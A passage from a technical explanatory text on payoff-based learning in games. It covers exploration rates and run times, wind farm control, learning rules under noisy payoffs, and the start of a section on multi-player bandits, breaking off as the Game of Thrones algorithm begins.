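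The one-bit method of Kiremitci and colleagues doesn't need interdependence either, but every player must hear from every other player in every round. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) extends the method to networks whose links can fail. In each phase, a player draws an action at random and mostly repeats it, but sometimes tries the alternatives to estimate their payoffs. It signals 1 only if no alternative seems better by more than a set tolerance, and then only with a probability that rises with the player's payoff.

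The designer chooses the target by setting the tolerance. The players look for the highest total payoff among the approximate equilibria if the tolerance is small, and among all profiles if it is unlimited. The designer can also replace the sum of payoffs with their product, which favours more even outcomes.

To cope with failing links, each player passes its neighbours a table of what it knows about everyone's signals in the last m phases. A player that receives several versions of an old signal takes a majority vote. If the network stays connected, m = n − 1 phases are enough for every signal to reach all n players. The method needs more communication than Menon and Baras's, in which messages only have to fill the gaps in the interaction graph.

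## Setting the exploration rate and estimating the run time

A learning rule that fits the payoffs and the game can still be too slow to use. Lowering the exploration rate ε increases the share of time the group spends at the best profile, but players experiment less often, so the group takes longer to leave a poor profile.

### The prisoner's dilemma at several exploration rates

Consider again the two-mood rule with c = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma of Marden and colleagues. Searching players play all four profiles equally often, and settle with a probability of about ε at mutual cooperation and about ε^(4/3) at any other profile. (They can also settle one after the other, but to leading order this triples all four probabilities and leaves their ratios unchanged.) Once settled, they stay equally long on average at every profile. The share of content time that they spend cooperating is therefore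 about

ε / (ε + 3ε^(4/3)) = 1 / (1 + 3ε^(1/3)).

Each player tries something new with probability ε² per round, and almost every trial leads to a new search. A content spell therefore lasts about 1/(2ε²) rounds.

| ε | Share of content time at mutual cooperation | Average content spell (rounds) | Average search (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61% | 5,000 | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 77% | 500,000 | about 1,200 |
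| 0.0001 | 88% | 50 million | about 12,000 |
| 0.0000054 | 95% | 17 billion | about 240,000 |

These are leading-order estimates. At one round per second, a spell of 17 billion rounds would last about 540 years, but the group needs this long only when it has to correct a mistake. If all players start discontent, they first settle after about 240,000 rounds, or just under three days, and they settle on mutual cooperation with a probability of 95 per cent. If they start out content with a poor profile, or first settle on one, they have to wait for a trial. Starting all players discontent is therefore better than giving them an arbitrary benchmark profile.

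The designer can shorten the spells in two ways without changing the rule. One is to lower c. In this game any c above 1 is enough, because the best total payoff W is 1 and so n − W is also 1. With c = 1.5, the spells in the last row of the table would last 40 million rounds instead of 17 billion, and the players would still be content more than 99 per cent of the time. To lower c this way, the designer must know roughly how high the best total payoff is.

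The other way is to scale up the payoffs. The highest payoff in the game is 2/3, so the designer can multiply all payoffs by almost 1.5, which widens the gap between the best total payoff and the next best from 1/3 to 1/2. By the same estimate, ε = 0.0003 would be enough for a share of 95 per cent, with spells of about 5 million rounds. The estimate is less accurate when some payoffs are close to 1, and a fuller calculation gives about 90 per cent.

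### More profiles, smaller gaps and more players

Suppose a game with n players has h action profiles, and every profile except the best has a total payoff that is lower by d. The best profile then receives about 1/(1 + (h − 1)ε^d) of the content time. For a share of 95 per cent, (h − 1)ε^d must be 1/19, and the average content spell is then

(19(h − 1))^(c/d) / n rounds.

The gap d is in the exponent, so it matters more than the number of profiles. With two players and c = 2:

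| Game | ε needed for 95% | Average content spell (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 profiles, gap 1/3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 profiles, gap 1/3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 profiles, gap 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10³⁴ |

In most games, many profiles are further than d below the best, and players spend less time at them than the formula assumes. A nearly optimal profile is also often good enough. A designer who would accept any profile within 0.1 of the maximum can ignore all smaller gaps.

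The exponent depends on the number of players, n, through c, which must be larger than n unless the designer knows more about the game. The players therefore need to know an upper bound on their number, and a loose bound makes their trials much rarer. If five players at ε = 0.1 set c for ten players, their trials are 100,000 times rarer than if they had set it for five.

Taupin and colleagues' version of the rule has the same trade-off, but the slope of its acceptance function F replaces 1/c in the formula.

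### Proved bounds on the run time

No learning rule can avoid long run times in all games. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that the number of bits players must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, if each player initially knows only its own payoff function. Under an uncoupled rule, players communicate only through their actions, each of which carries only a few bits, so the number of rounds can also grow exponentially. A payoff-based player knows less than an uncoupled one, so the same limit applies. Hart and Mansour also found that the number of bits needed to reach a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially.

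Stronger guarantees need restrictions on the game. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, study Blume's log-linear learning. Let N be the number of players, A the number of actions per player, η the permitted shortfall from the highest potential, and Δ the gap between the highest potential and the next highest value. Payoffs and the potential lie between 0 and 1. The expected potential is within η of the maximum after a number of rounds of order

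N²A⁵ (A^N/η)^(1/max(η, Δ)),

up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds covered only special classes of potential games and grew exponentially in 1/η. The new bound is polynomial in 1/η once η is smaller than Δ.

The degree of this polynomial can be very high. The formula above simplifies the theorem, whose explicit bound contains the factor exp(4/τ), where τ is the temperature. This factor raises the exponent of 1/η to about 4/Δ, so for Δ = 0.1 the bound grows roughly like (1/η)⁴⁰. For two players with ten actions each, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the bound exceeds 10¹⁶¹ rounds.

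Maddux and colleagues simulated games of this size in which both players receive the same payoff. One profile had a payoff of 1, another had 1 − Δ, and the other 98 had random payoffs below 1 − Δ. The players reached the required accuracy far sooner than the bound implies. They took longer when Δ fell from 0.15 to 0.075 and when η fell from 0.1 to 0.02, as the theorem predicts. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for planning a run. Maddux and colleagues have no lower bound to help judge how loose it is.

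The bound grows exponentially with N because there are A^N profiles. This growth is unavoidable for general potential games, since maximising an arbitrary potential is NP-complete. If the players are interchangeable, so that payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action, the number of rounds needed by a modified form of log-linear learning is polynomial in N. For example, thirty players with four actions each have about 10¹⁸ profiles, but only 5,456 possible distributions over the actions.

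The bound for binary log-linear learning is just eight times as large. None of these bounds applies to the payoff-based version, which was far slower in the game with targets L, M and T.

#### Large populations

Arieli and Young study weakly acyclic games in which members of a large population switch to better replies at random. If the random shocks affect each player separately, they can average out, and the time to get close to an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the population, even when the payoffs are very simple. If shocks affect many players at once and are sufficiently correlated, the time stays below a fixed limit for all sufficiently large populations.

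Correlated deviations help a group leave a poor state. Suppose the group can leave only if 30 per cent of the players deviate in the same round, and each deviates independently with probability 10 per cent. With 100 players, this happens less than once in four million rounds, and with 1,000 players less than once in 10⁶⁶. A shock that makes 30 per cent of players deviate together is equally likely for any population size. In an engineered system, a broadcast could produce such shocks by telling the players when to be more willing to experiment.

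*Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) summarises Kreindler and Young's definition of speed for this setting. All players start with the same action, and selection of the other action is fast if the expected number of revisions per player until half the population uses it stays below a limit that does not depend on population size. In some of these models, players observe a sample of other players' actions, so they know more than payoff-based players.

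*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) uses *payoff-based* in yet another sense. Under replicator dynamics, a player increases the probability of an action at a rate that depends on how much better it does than the player's average. The paper gives a condition, calculated from the payoffs, under which two players starting from given probabilities are sure to reach a particular strict equilibrium, and an upper bound on the time they need. In random games, as the number of actions grows, the condition holds for a rapidly shrinking share of the starting points that lead to the equilibrium. An analyst can use the method to verify a small system, but the learners must know the payoff that each of their actions would give.

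#### What one bit of communication saves

The one-bit method of Kiremitci and colleagues has a fixed exploration phase, so the designer can choose its length directly. Suppose the players want to measure how often they all signal 1 at each of M profiles, with an error of at most ξ. The probability that any of these measurements is further off is at most 2M·exp(−2Kξ²) after K rounds. If the system runs for T rounds in total, the exploration length that minimises the bound on the total loss is

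K = log(4MTξ²) / (2ξ²).

K grows only logarithmically with T and M, but halving ξ quadruples it, ignoring the logarithmic factor. A smaller ε makes the signals rarer, so it requires a smaller ξ. In the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.01, both players signal 1 at mutual cooperation in about 0.25 per cent of random rounds. With ξ = 0.0002 and a billion rounds in total, K is about 81 million.

That figure is a worst-case guarantee. A direct calculation for this game shows that, with a probability above 99.9 per cent, each player has more points for cooperating than for defecting after about 15,000 rounds. From then on, both always cooperate. At the same ε, the two-mood rule spends only 61 per cent of content time at mutual cooperation, however long it runs.

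### Lowering ε during the run

The designer can start with a high ε and gradually lower it instead of keeping it fixed. The players then search widely at first and spend more and more of their time at the best profile as ε falls. Menon and Baras use this method to make the two-mood rule converge.

As with safe experimentation, ε must fall slowly enough that the trial probabilities εₜ^c sum to infinity. Otherwise, the group can stay at a poor profile forever. With c = 2 and εₜ = 1/t, the expected number of further trials by both players together after round 1,000 is only 0.002. The schedule εₜ = t^(−1/c) is just slow enough, because it gives trial probabilities of 1/t, which sum to infinity.

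For log-linear learning, the same reasoning uses the highest resistance r that the group must overcome to leave an inferior profile. The group escapes with probability of about εₜ^r, so εₜ = t^(−1/r) is the fastest-decreasing schedule of this form that works. Since ε = exp(−1/τ), this means a temperature of τ = r/ln t, the logarithmic cooling used in simulated annealing. In the game with L, M and T, leaving the worse equilibrium under the payoff-based version with m = 2 has a resistance of 2.1. According to Maddux and colleagues, in 2017 Tatiana Tatarenko derived an asymptotic convergence rate for log-linear learning with a changing temperature.

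A falling ε does not save time if the target is fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma with εₜ = t^(−1/2), the players take about 60 billion rounds to reach a 95 per cent chance of cooperating, because that chance lags slightly behind the level that the current ε would eventually produce if held constant. A falling ε does, however, avoid the need to choose a final value in advance.

If the run length of T rounds is known, one can also use it to choose ε. Ten content spells are a reasonable minimum if the group is to recover from a bad start, which means setting nε^c = 10/T. With two players, c = 2 and a million rounds, ε is 0.0022, and the players cooperate mutually for about 72 per cent of content time. A run of this length cannot reach a 95 per cent share unless the designer lowers c, rescales the payoffs or relies on a good start.

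Lowering ε indefinitely is risky if the environment changes. Players under the two-mood rule become discontent when their payoffs change, so they notice if the current profile has become worse. But they then have to search before they settle again, which takes 2,400 times as long at ε = 0.0000054 as at ε = 0.01. If a different profile has become better but the current payoffs have not changed, they notice nothing until the next trial. A system in a changing environment therefore needs a minimum value of ε.

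### Wind farms

These run times matter in practice for wind farms. Marden and colleagues treat each turbine as a player and its axial induction factor, the fraction by which the rotor slows the wind, as its action. Oliva Gratacos (2017), in *In-operation learning of optimal wind farm operation strategy*, reports that wakes can reduce a farm's power by 30 to 40 per cent under certain conditions.

A standard model shows why a wind farm can produce more power when its front turbines extract less than they could. A turbine with an induction factor of a extracts a share 4a(1 − a)² of the wind's power, which peaks at about 59 per cent when a = 1/3. Right behind the rotor, the wind speed is 1 − 2a times the original. If a front turbine lowers a from 1/3 to 1/4, it loses about 5 per cent of its own power, but the wind speed right behind it rises from a third to a half of the original. The wind partly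 recovers before it reaches the next turbine, so the difference there is smaller. But because power depends on the cube of wind speed, even a small increase in speed can make up for the front turbine's loss.

Marden, Ruben and Pao (2013), in *A Model-Free Approach to Wind Farm Control Using Game Theoretic Methods*, applied safe experimentation and the two-mood rule to this problem. Under safe experimentation, every turbine has to know the farm's total power, while the two-mood rule needs less communication. Oliva Gratacos summarises their simulations and a later comparison by Gebraad and Van Wingerden (2015), in *Maximum power-point tracking control for wind farms*:

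| Simulated farm | Method | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 turbines in a row | Safe experimentation | About 400 rounds to 95% of maximum power |
| 3 turbines in a row | Two-mood rule | Up to 150,000 rounds to 95% of maximum power |
| 80 turbines | Safe experimentation | About 4,000 rounds to 95% of maximum power |
| 60 turbines | Safe experimentation | Up to 150 hours to the optimum |
| 60 turbines | Gradient methods | 0.6 hours |

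A farm whose turbines ignore each other already produces much of the maximum power, so reaching 95 per cent of that maximum achieves less than 95 per cent of the possible gain.

On a wind farm, each round must last long enough for the effect of a new setting to reach the turbines downwind. With rotors 100 metres across, a spacing of eight diameters and a wind speed of 8 metres per second, the wind takes 100 seconds to get from one turbine to the next, so a row of three needs rounds of at least 200 seconds. At 200 seconds a round, safe experimentation would take about 22 hours to complete its 400 rounds, and the two-mood rule would take almost a year to complete its 150,000. The wind's direction and speed will not stay constant for even 22 hours. If the turbines learn separately for 36 combinations of direction and speed, safe experimentation needs 22 hours in each combination, or about 33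 days in total if all are equally common. Oliva Gratacos concludes that both methods are too slow for real-time control.

Gebraad and Van Wingerden's methods are faster because they use knowledge about wakes. Each turbine uses the last two rounds to estimate how its setting affects its own output and that of its nearest downstream neighbour, then moves its setting in the direction that increases their sum. The methods also divide power by the cube of the wind speed, after allowing for the time the wind takes to arrive. Otherwise, a 10 per cent increase in wind speed would raise power by 33 per cent and look like a successful trial. The gains may be slightly smaller than with safe experimentation, because the methods can stop at a local maximum. The simpler version performs better when the wind direction changes, while the other produces more power in the main direction, for which the researchers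 tuned it.

Later work has also moved towards methods that learn more from each measurement. Oliva Gratacos tests Park and Law's Bayesian Ascent, which fits a statistical model to all previous settings and power measurements and chooses the next settings close to those that have worked well. In simulations with three and eight turbines, it improved efficiency reliably despite uncertain measurements. *A Data-Driven, Cooperative Approach for Wind Farm Control* describes wind tunnel tests of the same method, in which efficiency rose with almost no setbacks. With more turbines, the relative gain was larger but the method needed more rounds. Deljouyi (2020), in *Wind farm power output optimization using cooperative control methods*, keeps the game-theoretic approach and gives all turbines the same payoff. *WFCRL* (2025) is a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning on wind farms that uses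 the simulators FLORIS and FAST.Farm.

### Signs that ε is too low or too high

The players cannot tell whether their exploration rate is suitable, but an operator can work it out from their logs. Each player should log its action, payoff, benchmarks and mood, along with a shared round index. By combining the logs, the operator can count the content spells, measure the lengths of the spells and the searches, and list the profiles at which the players settled. The total payoff of each profile is the sum of the logged payoffs.

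When ε is too low, the log contains few spells. In the prisoner's dilemma at ε = 0.001, a million rounds contain about two spells. The total payoff looks stable, which is easy to mistake for success. Several runs from different starting points are a better test, because the group tends to stay wherever it first settled, and the runs will end at different profiles. A very long first search is another sign that ε is too low, since a low ε also makes players slow to accept a payoff.

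When ε is too high, the log contains many spells, but they are spread over many profiles, and the average total payoff is well below that of the best profile in the log. At ε = 0.01, a million rounds of the prisoner's dilemma contain about 200 spells, with about 120 at mutual cooperation and 25 at each of the other profiles. The operator can then try a lower ε. Dividing ε by ten should roughly double the ratio of cooperative spells to spells at any other profile, because 10^(1/3) is about 2.2. If the ratio does not change, the players are not selecting profiles by total payoff, and the cause may be a programming error or a failure of interdependence.

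As a separate check, the spells should last about 1/(nε^c) rounds on average. If they are much shorter and the logs show no trial at the moment they end, something other than the players' own experiments is changing the payoffs.

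## Learning from noisy payoffs

Most of the rules so far assume that an action profile pays the same amount every time. But a turbine in gusty wind or a driver delayed by an accident receives different payoffs from one round to the next, even if nobody changes action. This noise alone can make a player stop being content.

### Why noise defeats the mood-based rules

Noisy payoff measurements almost never repeat exactly, so a content player under the two-mood rule reacts in every round as if another player had changed its action. It then stays content only with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the payoff it has just measured.

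In the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.001 and noisy payoffs, two cooperating players each have about a 3 per cent chance of staying content in a given round, and the chance that both do is 0.1 per cent. Without noise, they would keep cooperating for about 500,000 rounds. With noise, they stop almost immediately and then choose nearly at random, so both cooperate in about a quarter of rounds instead of three quarters. A payoff error in the sixth decimal place is enough to cause this. Lowering ε makes it worse, because the players then accept their payoffs even less often.

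The extra moods of trial-and-error learning give little protection against noise. A content player becomes discontent after two low payoffs in a row, which takes six rounds on average if each measurement is equally likely to fall above or below the benchmark payoff. It happens sooner if the player has raised its benchmark after two lucky measurements.

If the noise is small and bounded, players can ignore small differences in payoff. Suppose a player's different payoffs are at least 0.1 apart and each measurement is off by at most 0.02. Two measurements of the same payoff then differ by at most 0.04, and measurements of different payoffs differ by at least 0.06. A player that reacts only to differences above 0.05 never raises a false alarm. This works only if the error is below a quarter of the smallest payoff gap. With unbounded noise, any threshold allows some false alarms, and even rare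 ones matter when players should stay content for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Where random rewards do not depend on such fine distinctions, players can also estimate the rewards first and then run a mood-based rule on the fixed estimates, as in some methods for assigning each player a different item.

### Sample experimentation

Simple experimentation is also vulnerable, since one lucky measurement can make a player adopt a worse action. Marden and colleagues therefore designed sample experimentation, in which players compare averages instead of single payoffs:

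1. Play a random action and make it the benchmark action.
2. Keep this benchmark for a phase of m rounds. In each round, play it with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, play one of the other actions, all with equal probability.
3. At the end of the phase, calculate the average payoff of each action over the rounds in which it was played. Give an action that was never played a value below any possible payoff.
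4. List the actions whose average is higher than that of the benchmark action by at least δ, the tolerance.
5. If the list is empty, keep the benchmark. Otherwise, keep it with probability ω, the inertia, or switch to a random action from the list with probability 1 − ω.
6. Start a new phase.

Inertia breaks the loop in which two vehicles keep moving together from one target to the other. With ω = 0.5, there is a 50% chance in each phase that exactly one moves, so they take two phases on average to split up.

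The theorem covers weakly acyclic games with payoffs scaled to a range of at most 1. Let α be a number such that any two different payoffs of the same player differ by more than α. The designer chooses a tolerance δ between 0 and α, an inertia ω between 0 and 1, and an exploration rate that satisfies

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ < min{ (α − δ)/4, δ/4, 1 − p }.

If m is large enough, the n players are at a pure Nash equilibrium in every sufficiently late round with probability at least p. The noise must have a mean of zero and be independent from round to round. It can be of any size, but more noise requires a longer phase.

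The left-hand side is the probability that at least one player tries something in a given round. These trials distort everybody's averages, because a player may test an action while somebody else is away from its benchmark. Since payoffs have a range of 1, the distortion is at most the probability of such a trial. The fours appear because each comparison involves four errors, a distortion and a sampling error for both the trial action and the benchmark action. If each error is below δ/4, their sum is below δ, so an action that is no better than the benchmark cannot get onto the list. If each is below (α − δ)/4, an action that is truly better gains at least δ in the averages and always gets onto the list.

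When the lists are accurate, the benchmarks follow one-player improvements often enough to reach an equilibrium with probability 1. A longer phase makes inaccurate lists rarer, so the players spend almost all their time at an equilibrium. The last term, 1 − p, is needed because a trial also takes the group away from the equilibrium for a round.

#### An example with ten players

Suppose ten players have five actions each, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first two terms of the minimum are both 0.0125, so (1 − ε)¹⁰ must be above 0.9875, which means ε must be below about 0.00126. This bound on ε is enough for any p up to 98.75 per cent. For p = 99 per cent, ε must be below about 0.001.

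At the first limit, a player tries each of its four alternatives about once in 3,180 rounds. Collecting 100 samples of each takes about 318,000 rounds, or almost four days at one round per second, and the player can then change its benchmark only once. For a given number of samples, the phase length grows in proportion to the number of players, so 100 players would need about 3.2 million rounds.

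The theorem does not give an explicit value for m, and whether 100 samples are enough depends on the noise. If a single measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.01, a fifth of the tolerance. If a single measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3, the figure for the average is 0.03, and an action that pays exactly as much as the benchmark gets onto the list by luck about 5 per cent of the time. An action that pays 0.1 less does so only about once in 3.5 million tests. These figures leave out the effect of other players' trials. Noise is therefore much less likely to disrupt an equilibrium at which every change of action lowers the payoff of the player who makes it than an equilibrium with ties.

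#### Phases that start at different times

The proof assumes that all players start and end their phases together, so that no player changes its benchmark while others are testing. Marden and colleagues explain why inertia makes this assumption unnecessary. Players with a non-empty list still keep their benchmarks with probability ω, so there is always some chance that everybody does so long enough for a player to complete a phase and get an accurate list.

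If the ten players have phases of equal length but different starting times, each of the other nine reaches one decision point during any one player's phase. The probability that none of them moves is at least ω⁹, where ω is the inertia. This is 23 per cent for ω = 0.85 but only 0.2 per cent for ω = 0.5, so high inertia is useful when the players have no common clock.

#### Noisy traffic

Marden and colleagues reran their simulation of 1000 drivers on the road network without tolls, adding noise with a variance of 0.1 to each driver's payoff. They used ε = 0.25 per cent, δ = 0.002, m = 500,000 and ω = 0.85. Most drivers took the equilibrium route under both simple and sample experimentation, but noise disturbed simple experimentation more. Sample experimentation ran for about 60 phases, or 30 million rounds, compared with 10,000 rounds for simple experimentation.

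These settings are far outside the range the theorem covers. At least one driver experiments in about 92 per cent of rounds, whereas the condition allows at most 0.05 per cent for this tolerance. The condition also covers games in which a single experiment changes another player's payoff by the full range, but here one driver changes the delay on a road by only 0.001.

The phases were also too short to average out the noise. Each driver tried each of the three other routes about 400 times per phase, so the average had a standard deviation of about 0.015, several times the tolerance. Drivers must often have switched by mistake. These mistakes correct themselves in this game because the main route becomes faster when drivers leave it. They would not correct themselves this way in an assignment problem where one wrong move does a lot of harm.

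### Aspiration-based learning automata

Instead of dividing time into phases, a player can change its behaviour only slightly after each payoff. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, develops such a rule. Each player keeps a list of probabilities over its actions and an aspiration level, which is a slow-moving average of its payoffs. In each round, it does the following:

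1. With probability 1 − ε, draw an action from the list of probabilities. Otherwise, draw one at random with equal probabilities.
2. Receive a payoff u, which must be positive. If u is at least as high as the aspiration level ρ, set the reinforcement φ to u. If not, set φ to u − ζ(ρ − u), or to a small positive floor h if that is higher.
3. Raise the probability x of the action just played to x + sφ(1 − x), where s is a small step size, and scale down the other probabilities to match.
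4. Move the aspiration level slightly towards u, by a much smaller step than the one used for the probabilities.

Suppose a player has two equally likely actions, with s = 0.06, ζ = 30 and h = 0.04. Playing an action that yields a payoff of 3 raises its probability from 50 to 59 per cent if the player's aspiration level is 3 or lower, but only to 50.1 per cent if the aspiration level is 4. Any action that a player repeats becomes more likely, but very slowly if its payoff is below the aspiration level.

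Learning automata filter the payoff measurements, so a single odd one cannot make a player switch abruptly. The companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), builds on learning automata partly because of this filtering and partly because they do not need synchronised exploration phases.

#### What the theorems guarantee

Chasparis proves that in weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs, the stochastically stable states are all pure Nash equilibria as the exploration rate, the step size and the floor h go to zero. The theorem also requires that a player who moves alone from an equilibrium to a non-equilibrium profile always gets a lower payoff. The noise must be bounded, and the bound goes to zero in the same limit. This is much stricter than the condition for sample experimentation, which allows noise of any size.

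In the proof, the resistance of a move is the negative logarithm of its probability. After a single trial, a player settles on an action with a higher payoff than before with resistance proportional to 1/u, where u is the new payoff. If the new payoff is lower, the resistance is proportional to 1/h. Leaving an equilibrium always involves a move to a lower payoff, and as h shrinks, the resistance of that move becomes far greater than that of any improvement.

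A second theorem determines which equilibria can be stable. They are the ones that players can reach from the other profiles at the lowest total cost, adding up 1/u over the improving moves. Chasparis tested this on a stag hunt game, in which cooperating on A pays most but B is safer:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **Row plays B** | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

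From either mixed profile, moving to (A, A) gives the mover 5, and moving to (B, B) gives it 4. The lowest-resistance tree rooted at (A, A) has two improving moves, with total resistance 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40. A tree rooted at (B, B) must use at least one move to (B, B), so its improving moves have total resistance of at least 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45. Both trees also contain one exit from the other equilibrium, with resistance 1/h. The rule therefore selects (A, A).

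Without the aspiration level, the same learning automata select (B, B), because a player who deviates alone loses 3 at (B, B) but only 2 at (A, A). In simulations with ten runs per setting, players without aspirations rarely played (A, A), with or without noise. With aspirations, the share of rounds at (A, A) approached 100 per cent as the runs became longer. A smaller step size reduces fluctuations but makes the players take longer to reach (A, A).

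This does not guarantee that the rule always finds the best equilibrium. In the game with L, M and T, marginal-contribution payoffs are zero when both vehicles choose L, so the designer first has to add a constant, such as 1, to every payoff. Vehicle 1 can then move from that profile to M for a payoff of 10. When vehicle 1 is on M and vehicle 2 is on T, either vehicle can move to L for a payoff of 11. The minimum-weight trees rooted at the two equilibria both use these payoffs, so both have weight 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/h, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the equilibrium that covers 19 rather than the one that covers 11.

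### Log-linear learning with noisy payoffs

In potential games, some guarantees under noise do concern the best equilibrium. Leslie and Marden (2011), in *Equilibrium selection in potential games with noisy rewards*, prove that under a version of payoff-based log-linear learning, only the profiles with the highest potential are stochastically stable, even when payoffs include independent noise with mean zero and bounded variance.

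The main difficulty is that lowering the temperature τ does not make a player more careful if its measurements are noisy. Suppose one action pays 0.1 less than another, and a player compares them using a single measurement of each, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. The worse action looks better about 24 per cent of the time, so the player accepts the loss at least that often at any temperature. The move to the worse action therefore has zero resistance, and the process no longer favours the highest potential.

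Ali, Coucheney and Coupechoux (2019), in *Distributed Learning in Noisy-Potential Games for Resource Allocation in D2D Networks*, calculate how much averaging binary log-linear learning needs to solve this problem. If each action is sampled only once, their result requires bounded noise. When the noise lies in an interval of width ℓ and the game has h action profiles, the stable profiles have a potential within 2ℓ(h − 1) of the maximum. For five players with four actions each and a gap of 0.1 between the highest and second-highest potential, ℓ would have to be below 0.00005 for this bound to guarantee the optimum.

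With N samples of each action, the guarantee holds for much larger noise. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, measured as a share of the highest potential, a sufficient number is

N ≥ 4σ² (ln(4/ξ) + 2/τ) / (τ²(1 − ξ)²),

where the designer can choose any ξ between 0 and 1 to make N as small as possible. With σ = 0.1, this requires 13 samples at τ = 0.22 (which corresponds to ε = 0.01), 106 at τ = 0.1 and about 83,000 at τ = 0.01. N grows roughly with 1/τ³ because a misleading average has to be rarer than the rarest deliberate loss, and deliberate losses become exponentially rarer as the temperature falls.

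Ali and colleagues also lower the temperature gradually, with τ = 1/ln(1 + t) in iteration t, and prove that the players then converge to the highest potential with probability 1. The number of samples has to increase, but only slowly. For σ = 0.1, it is about 38 after a thousand iterations and 260 after a million.

They simulated a mobile network in which 5 ordinary users and 15 users with direct links to nearby devices shared 5 channels. With one sample and a noise range of 5 or 10 per cent, the total data rate fluctuated strongly over 500 iterations. With enough samples, it settled at the maximum, which was higher than the rate from a greedy method that knew the channels exactly. At their temperature of 0.01, the formula for bounded noise requires more than 10,000 samples of each action even for a noise range of 5 per cent.

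This method uses more information than a payoff-based rule. A base station chooses which user may move, keeps the others still during the test, collects data rates from everybody on the two channels involved, and calculates that user's marginal contributions.

Maddux and colleagues consider bounded errors that need not average to zero, as with a badly calibrated sensor. Their result applies to Blume's rule, which is not payoff-based. If no error exceeds τ/2, they can bound both the run time and the shortfall from the highest potential. But the error term in the shortfall bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of players, so the bound is useful only for very small errors.

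### Noisy communication links

Noise can also affect the messages players receive about each other's actions. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies players who each choose between two actions and receive a payoff for every neighbour that makes the same choice. The size of this payoff depends on the neighbour. One player at a time updates by log-linear learning, using messages about its neighbours' actions. Some links flip a message with probability p, and others lose it with probability q.

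If the player averages over many messages before it updates, the noise multiplies all payoff differences by κ, which is 1 − 2p for links that flip messages with probability p and 1 − q for links that lose them with probability q. The long-run shares still follow the log-linear formula, but at a temperature of τ/κ instead of τ. If a link flips 10 per cent of messages, κ is 0.8 and the players act as if the temperature were 25 per cent higher. The designer can compensate exactly by multiplying the temperature by 0.8.

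If the player instead treats a single message as true, the shares generally have no such formula. Akyol and Vasconcelos show that the two cases give similar shares at high temperatures, but the shares can differ greatly at low ones. With two players and p = 0.1, a player at a very low temperature copies the message it receives, so the two choose the same action in only about 90 per cent of rounds. With averaging, this share approaches 100 per cent as the temperature falls. Sending each message K times gives results between the two, approaching those of full averaging as K grows.

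The analysis assumes that players hear their neighbours' actions and know the weights, so they can calculate the payoff of both actions. In the averaging case, they also act as if they knew the error rates of the links. A payoff-based player has none of this information, and noise in its own measurements does not shrink payoff differences by a known factor that the designer could correct for.

### Some equilibrium or the best one

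The choice of rule determines whether noise costs only time or also leads to a worse assignment. For the game with L, M and T and marginal-contribution payoffs, the theorems give these results:

| Rule | Noise allowed | What a player needs | Value covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample experimentation | Zero mean, any size | Its own payoff | 11 or 19 |
| Aspiration-based automata | Bounded, shrinking to zero | Its own payoff, made positive | 11 or 19 |
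| Leslie and Marden's rule | Zero mean, bounded variance | Its own payoff | 19 |
| Binary log-linear learning with averages | Zero mean, bounded or normal | Measurements of two actions while the others stay put | 19 |

The last two rules reach 19 only because the payoffs are marginal contributions. None of the four theorems concerns the highest total payoff, so they don't guarantee maximum power for a wind farm whose turbines can measure only their own output. Its operator would have to add averaging to the two-mood rule and test the result in simulation.

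## Assigning each player a different item

In one common kind of assignment problem, players can reach the highest total payoff even when rewards are noisy. Each of N players chooses one of K items, where K is at least N, and players who choose the same item all get nothing. Radio channels are the standard example, because two devices that transmit on the same channel at the same time both fail. A player alone on an item receives a random reward whose average depends on both the player and the item, since a channel that works well for one device may be weak for another.

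Researchers call this problem a multi-player bandit. In the original bandit problem, a single gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is the expected total reward of the best fixed assignment over T rounds minus the total reward the players earn.

Bistritz and Leshem (2018), in *Game of Thrones*, use an example with these average rewards:

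| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| **Player 2** | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| **Player 3** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The best assignment gives item 3 to player 1, item 2 to player 2 and item 1 to player 3, for a total of 1.55. Players who stayed with the second-best assignment, which totals 1.2, would lose 0.35 per round, or 350,000 over a million rounds. Under good rules, regret grows like log T, so doubling T adds only a fixed amount. No rule can guarantee slower growth in general, because even a gambler playing alone cannot achieve it.

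With as many items as players, every one-to-one assignment is a pure Nash equilibrium, since a player that moves always causes a collision. The example has six such equilibria, with totals from 0.6 to 1.55, so a rule that only guarantees reaching some equilibrium could settle on a poor one. Having each player run a single-player bandit method is also unreliable. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) reports that this works well on average, but that in some runs the regret appears to grow in proportion to T.

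### The Game of Thrones algorithm

Bistritz and Leshem's algorithm runs in epochs k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each epoch has three phases:

1. **Exploration**, for c₁k^δ rounds. Each player picks items at random and averages the rewards it gets from each item, leaving out collisions.
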